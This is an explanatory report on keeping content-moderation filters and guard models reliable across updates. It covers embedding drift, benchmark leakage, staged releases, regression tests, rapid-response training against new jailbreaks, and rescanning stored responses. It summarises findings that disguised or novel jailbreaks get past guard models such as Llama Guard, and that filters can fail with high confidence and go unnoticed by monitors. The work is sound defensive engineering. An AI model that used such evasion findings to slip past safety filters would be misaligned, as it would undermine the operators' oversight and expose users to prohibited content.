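Replacing the main model can break a detector that uses that model's internal numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes from a text, and then added noise to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, fell from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier was still more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes, so an operator who monitored only average confidence might not have noticed the failure. The simulation may be too harsh, because random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length.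 Sahoo and colleagues also caution that real updates may behave differently.

A new model also changes what a text-only filter receives. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 refused far less often than earlier OpenAI models. If a new model answers requests that the old one refused, more of its responses may contain prohibited content, even if users ask for the same things.

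Users' topics and vocabulary change too. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier of Stack Exchange questions (not a safety filter). Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, while quarterly retraining kept it mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that most language models were worse at recognising hateful text from 2022 than from 2017. When a sentence contained a newly coined word, six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10% of the time.

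Monitoring all traffic for such changes can miss the most important ones. If 100 of ten million responses are prohibited and all 100 take a new form, the traffic as a whole will look the same. *DriftGuard* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the risk of missed harm separately from general changes in the text.

Attackers deliberately change their methods. In a small test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It caught between 12% and 50% of the same requests when they were disguised, depending on which of three disguises the team used.

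### High scores on public tests

If developers train a detector on public test items, deliberately or by accident, its score on those items overstates how well it handles new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right.

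Part of the drop in Young's results comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a model that never blocked anything would have scored 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, remove this effect. They show ranges because the paper does not report each model's results on the ten harmless new prompts.

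| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still very large. Llama Guard's drop mostly disappears, because it caught few harmful prompts in either set. Young cannot prove that public prompts leaked into training data, and the new prompts were also written to be difficult. All of them were requests rather than responses, so the size of the drop may not carry over to checking outputs before storage.

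*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) identifies one reason test scores can overstate how well a classifier handles new data. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested on a dataset left out of training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time.

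Training on a benchmark's own policies has a similar effect. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding the policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small detector's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two others rose only slightly.

A public test can also become too easy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect safety scores on Naphade's prompts because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before the models answered. So the test cannot show which provider's filter is better, or how much harmless text either would block.

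### A release routine

An operator should record the exact versions of the policy, detector, thresholds and tests before making any comparisons. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, had to leave one version of their own detector out of their comparisons because they were unsure where it came from. Versions of hosted detectors are harder to identify. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research showing that Perspective API's scores varied significantly between evaluation periods. An operator who uses a hosted detector can send it the same few hundred harmless texts every week and investigate any change in the scores.

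New test cases come from reviews of blocked outputs, appeals, red-teaming and bug bounties. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. It has also drafted a five-level scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A similar scale could help an operator decide which failures to fix first.

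Some failures happen by chance, especially if the detector is a language model that can give different verdicts on the same text. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026), which concerns model training, counts a task as a failure only if the model fails all three attempts in each of three runs. A confirmed miss should go into the test suite with a similar harmless item.

The operator then divides the cases into those the developers may train on and those they may not. Fomin's results suggest holding back whole sources, such as everything from one red team, because items held back at random would share a style with the training items from the same source. If developers keep choosing whichever version of the filter scores best on the held-back cases, the scores will gradually become inflated, so the operator needs to add new cases regularly.

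The next step is shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for a month in December 2025. Reviewers can focus on the responses where the old and new filters disagree. Suppose a million responses include 300 that only the old filter blocks and 400 that only the new one blocks. At two minutes each, reviewers can read all 700 in about 23 hours and learn which filter was right more often. They won't find prohibited responses that both filters missed, so the held-back cases are still necessary.

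The operator should compare misses and wrong blocks separately for each category, because an overall average can hide poor performance in one category. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), guard models had an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech under Instagram's rules but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation.

If the results are good, the operator can release the new filter to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Assigning filters by user rather than by response prevents two filters from applying different rules to one person's history. The first stage can reveal only serious faults. If the filter normally blocks 0.05% of a million daily responses, 1% of traffic produces about five blocks a day, and chance alone would at least double that on about 3% of days. At 10% of traffic, a jump from 50 blocks to 100 would be too large to attribute to chance.

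The operator should keep the old filter available throughout the release to be able to switch back at once. After switching back, the operator can recover wrongly blocked responses only if they were quarantined. Any prohibited responses that the faulty version saved will still be in the store, so the operator should run the old filter on everything saved during the failed release.

### When a patch causes new errors

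Suppose a filter misses malware written as spreadsheet macros, which are small programs that run inside a spreadsheet. The developers retrain the filter on examples of this malware and run the test suite again.

| Test group | Items | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious macros | 60 | 54 missed | 2 missed |
| Other malware | 300 | 6 missed | 6 missed |
| Harmless macros | 400 | 2 blocked | 38 blocked |
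| Other harmless responses | 6,000 | 2 blocked | 2 blocked |

After the patch, the filter blocks 9.5% of harmless macros, up from 0.5%, probably because the new training examples led it to classify any macro as malware. A single accuracy figure would still show an improvement, because the total number of errors falls from 64 to 48. The developers catch the problem with a regression test that uses limits they set for each group before the patch, such as blocking no more than 1% of harmless macros. They stop the release and add harmless macros to the training data.

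Testing only the case that failed would have missed the problem. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs made inside a language model, also checks for new faults around each repaired failure.

Neves and colleagues found the reverse trade-off. When they changed the balance of their training data, precision rose by 0.034 but recall fell by 0.41. Their test had only 50 items, so the exact figures mean little, but a team that sees recall fall that far should find out why before releasing the filter.

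### Learning from a few examples

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how well a filter could learn to block a new kind of jailbreak from a handful of examples. They had a language model write 1,000 variations for each of six kinds of attack, and tried five ways of using them. The best was to fine-tune a filter that checks requests. After seeing one real example of each kind, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of modified versions by more than 15. Without the variations, about 12% of all the test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the filter trained on the full set.

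All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though fine-tuning had the smallest effect. The tests may somewhat understate this problem, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may not be enough where one harmful answer could do serious damage, because an attack has to succeed at least once before anyone can respond.

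Yang and colleagues followed with a much smaller filter that detects unusual requests and trains on them one at a time. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates. Its F1 on ordinary requests stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% when they retrained all of the filter's parameters instead of a small part. However, 640 of the 954 ordinary requests were harmful, so a filter that blocked every request would also get an F1 of about 80%. The fully retrained version may therefore have learned to block almost everything. A separate false-positive rate would show whether it had.

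*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from live use. It describes how the security company Sangfor updates its filter for requests and responses. Staff confirm a new problem and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless, and the system selects the ones that are difficult for the current filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

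Ming and colleagues give both error rates for two of the updates:

| New problem | Harmful caught, before and after | Harmless blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| A new style of jailbreak | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

In the second case, the old filter already caught the attacks, but only by blocking two thirds of harmless text in the same style. The gambling update blocked 8.0% of harmless items when the team kept more of the easy training items on the side where the filter was weaker, compared with 1.5% when it kept more on the side where the filter was stronger.

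Sangfor releases an update if its F1 on the new problem is at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier problem has fallen by no more than 5 points. Each update starts from the same base model and trains on all the data collected so far, so the company can discard a bad one without affecting the next. The rule compares each version only with the one before, so a filter that lost 4 points on the same problem in each of five updates would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. This didn't happen in the six published updates, where the score on the first problem stayed between 95% and 97%. Also comparing each version with the best earlier one would prevent this gradual decline.

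An F1 of 95% is also a weak requirement for a storage check. Even the successful gambling update blocked 1.5% of the harmless test items. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 150,000 of ten million ordinary responses. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, but the operator would need to measure it before release.

Detecting new problems automatically is harder than learning from them. Yang and colleagues' filter updates itself only when a request looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it flagged nothing as unusual and so never updated. Someone still has to read user reports and samples of what the filter allowed.

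### Whether to scan stored responses again

Improving a live filter affects only future responses, but an operator can also run an improved storage check on responses already stored. No published measurements of such rescans seem to exist, so the figures here are invented or come from earlier examples.

In the earlier example of ten million responses, the old filter blocked 90 prohibited ones and about 5,000 permitted ones, and let ten prohibited ones into the store. Suppose a new filter finds six of those ten and has the same false-positive rate, 0.05%. If its mistakes were unrelated to the old filter's, it would also flag about 5,000 permitted responses, which would take 167 hours to review. Two filters usually make some of the same mistakes, so it should flag fewer permitted responses than that.

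People may have relied on these saved responses for months, so the application should not delete flagged ones automatically. It can take them off public pages and out of agents' memory until a reviewer decides.

Rechecking stored responses is practical if the first detector is fast. At the speed that Xin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, ten million responses would take about 78 hours on one machine. The operator can reduce this time by using the scores saved when responses first passed to choose which ones to recheck. In the earlier sampling example, nine of the ten misses were among the 1% of allowed responses that had scored above 0.1. Saved scores don't help with a new rule, because the old detector was not designed to detect that content.

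What to scan depends on what changed:

| Change | Ordinary stores | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| The policy bans something new | Scan for the new category | No need |
| The policy allows more | No need | Scan the affected category |
| The detector improves | Start with public pages, shared memory and high old scores | Scan everything |
| A faulty version was in use | Scan everything saved in that period | Scan everything blocked in that period |

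Rescanning quarantined responses with a new filter takes little compute and may do the most good. Suppose the new filter clears 3,500 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked responses, but also two of the 90 that were prohibited. Restoring everything it clears returns 1,750 permitted responses for each prohibited one. That is reasonable for private chat histories if the operator considers storing a prohibited response less than 1,750 times as bad as blocking a permitted one. For public pages, a reviewer should check each response before it is restored. The system should notify the user when a response is restored, and it can use the block record to find which store the response was meant for. If quarantined responses are deleted after 30 days, those blocked in October will be gone before a filter released in December can rescan them.

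When a rescan finds prohibited content, the operator has to look for copies in caches, search indexes and datasets. Deleting an item from a training set does not remove it from a model already trained on it. A legal hold or the US rules on reported CSAM may prevent deletion.

Operators usually cannot edit backups, so the simplest solution is to store a separate list of the identifiers of deleted responses. When an operator restores a backup, a program deletes the listed responses before any user or agent can read the data. Each identifier should stay on the list until every backup that could contain the response has expired. If backups expire after 90 days, this means at least 90 days after the last such backup was made. If each response has its own encryption key, destroying the key also works, provided the backups do not contain the keys.
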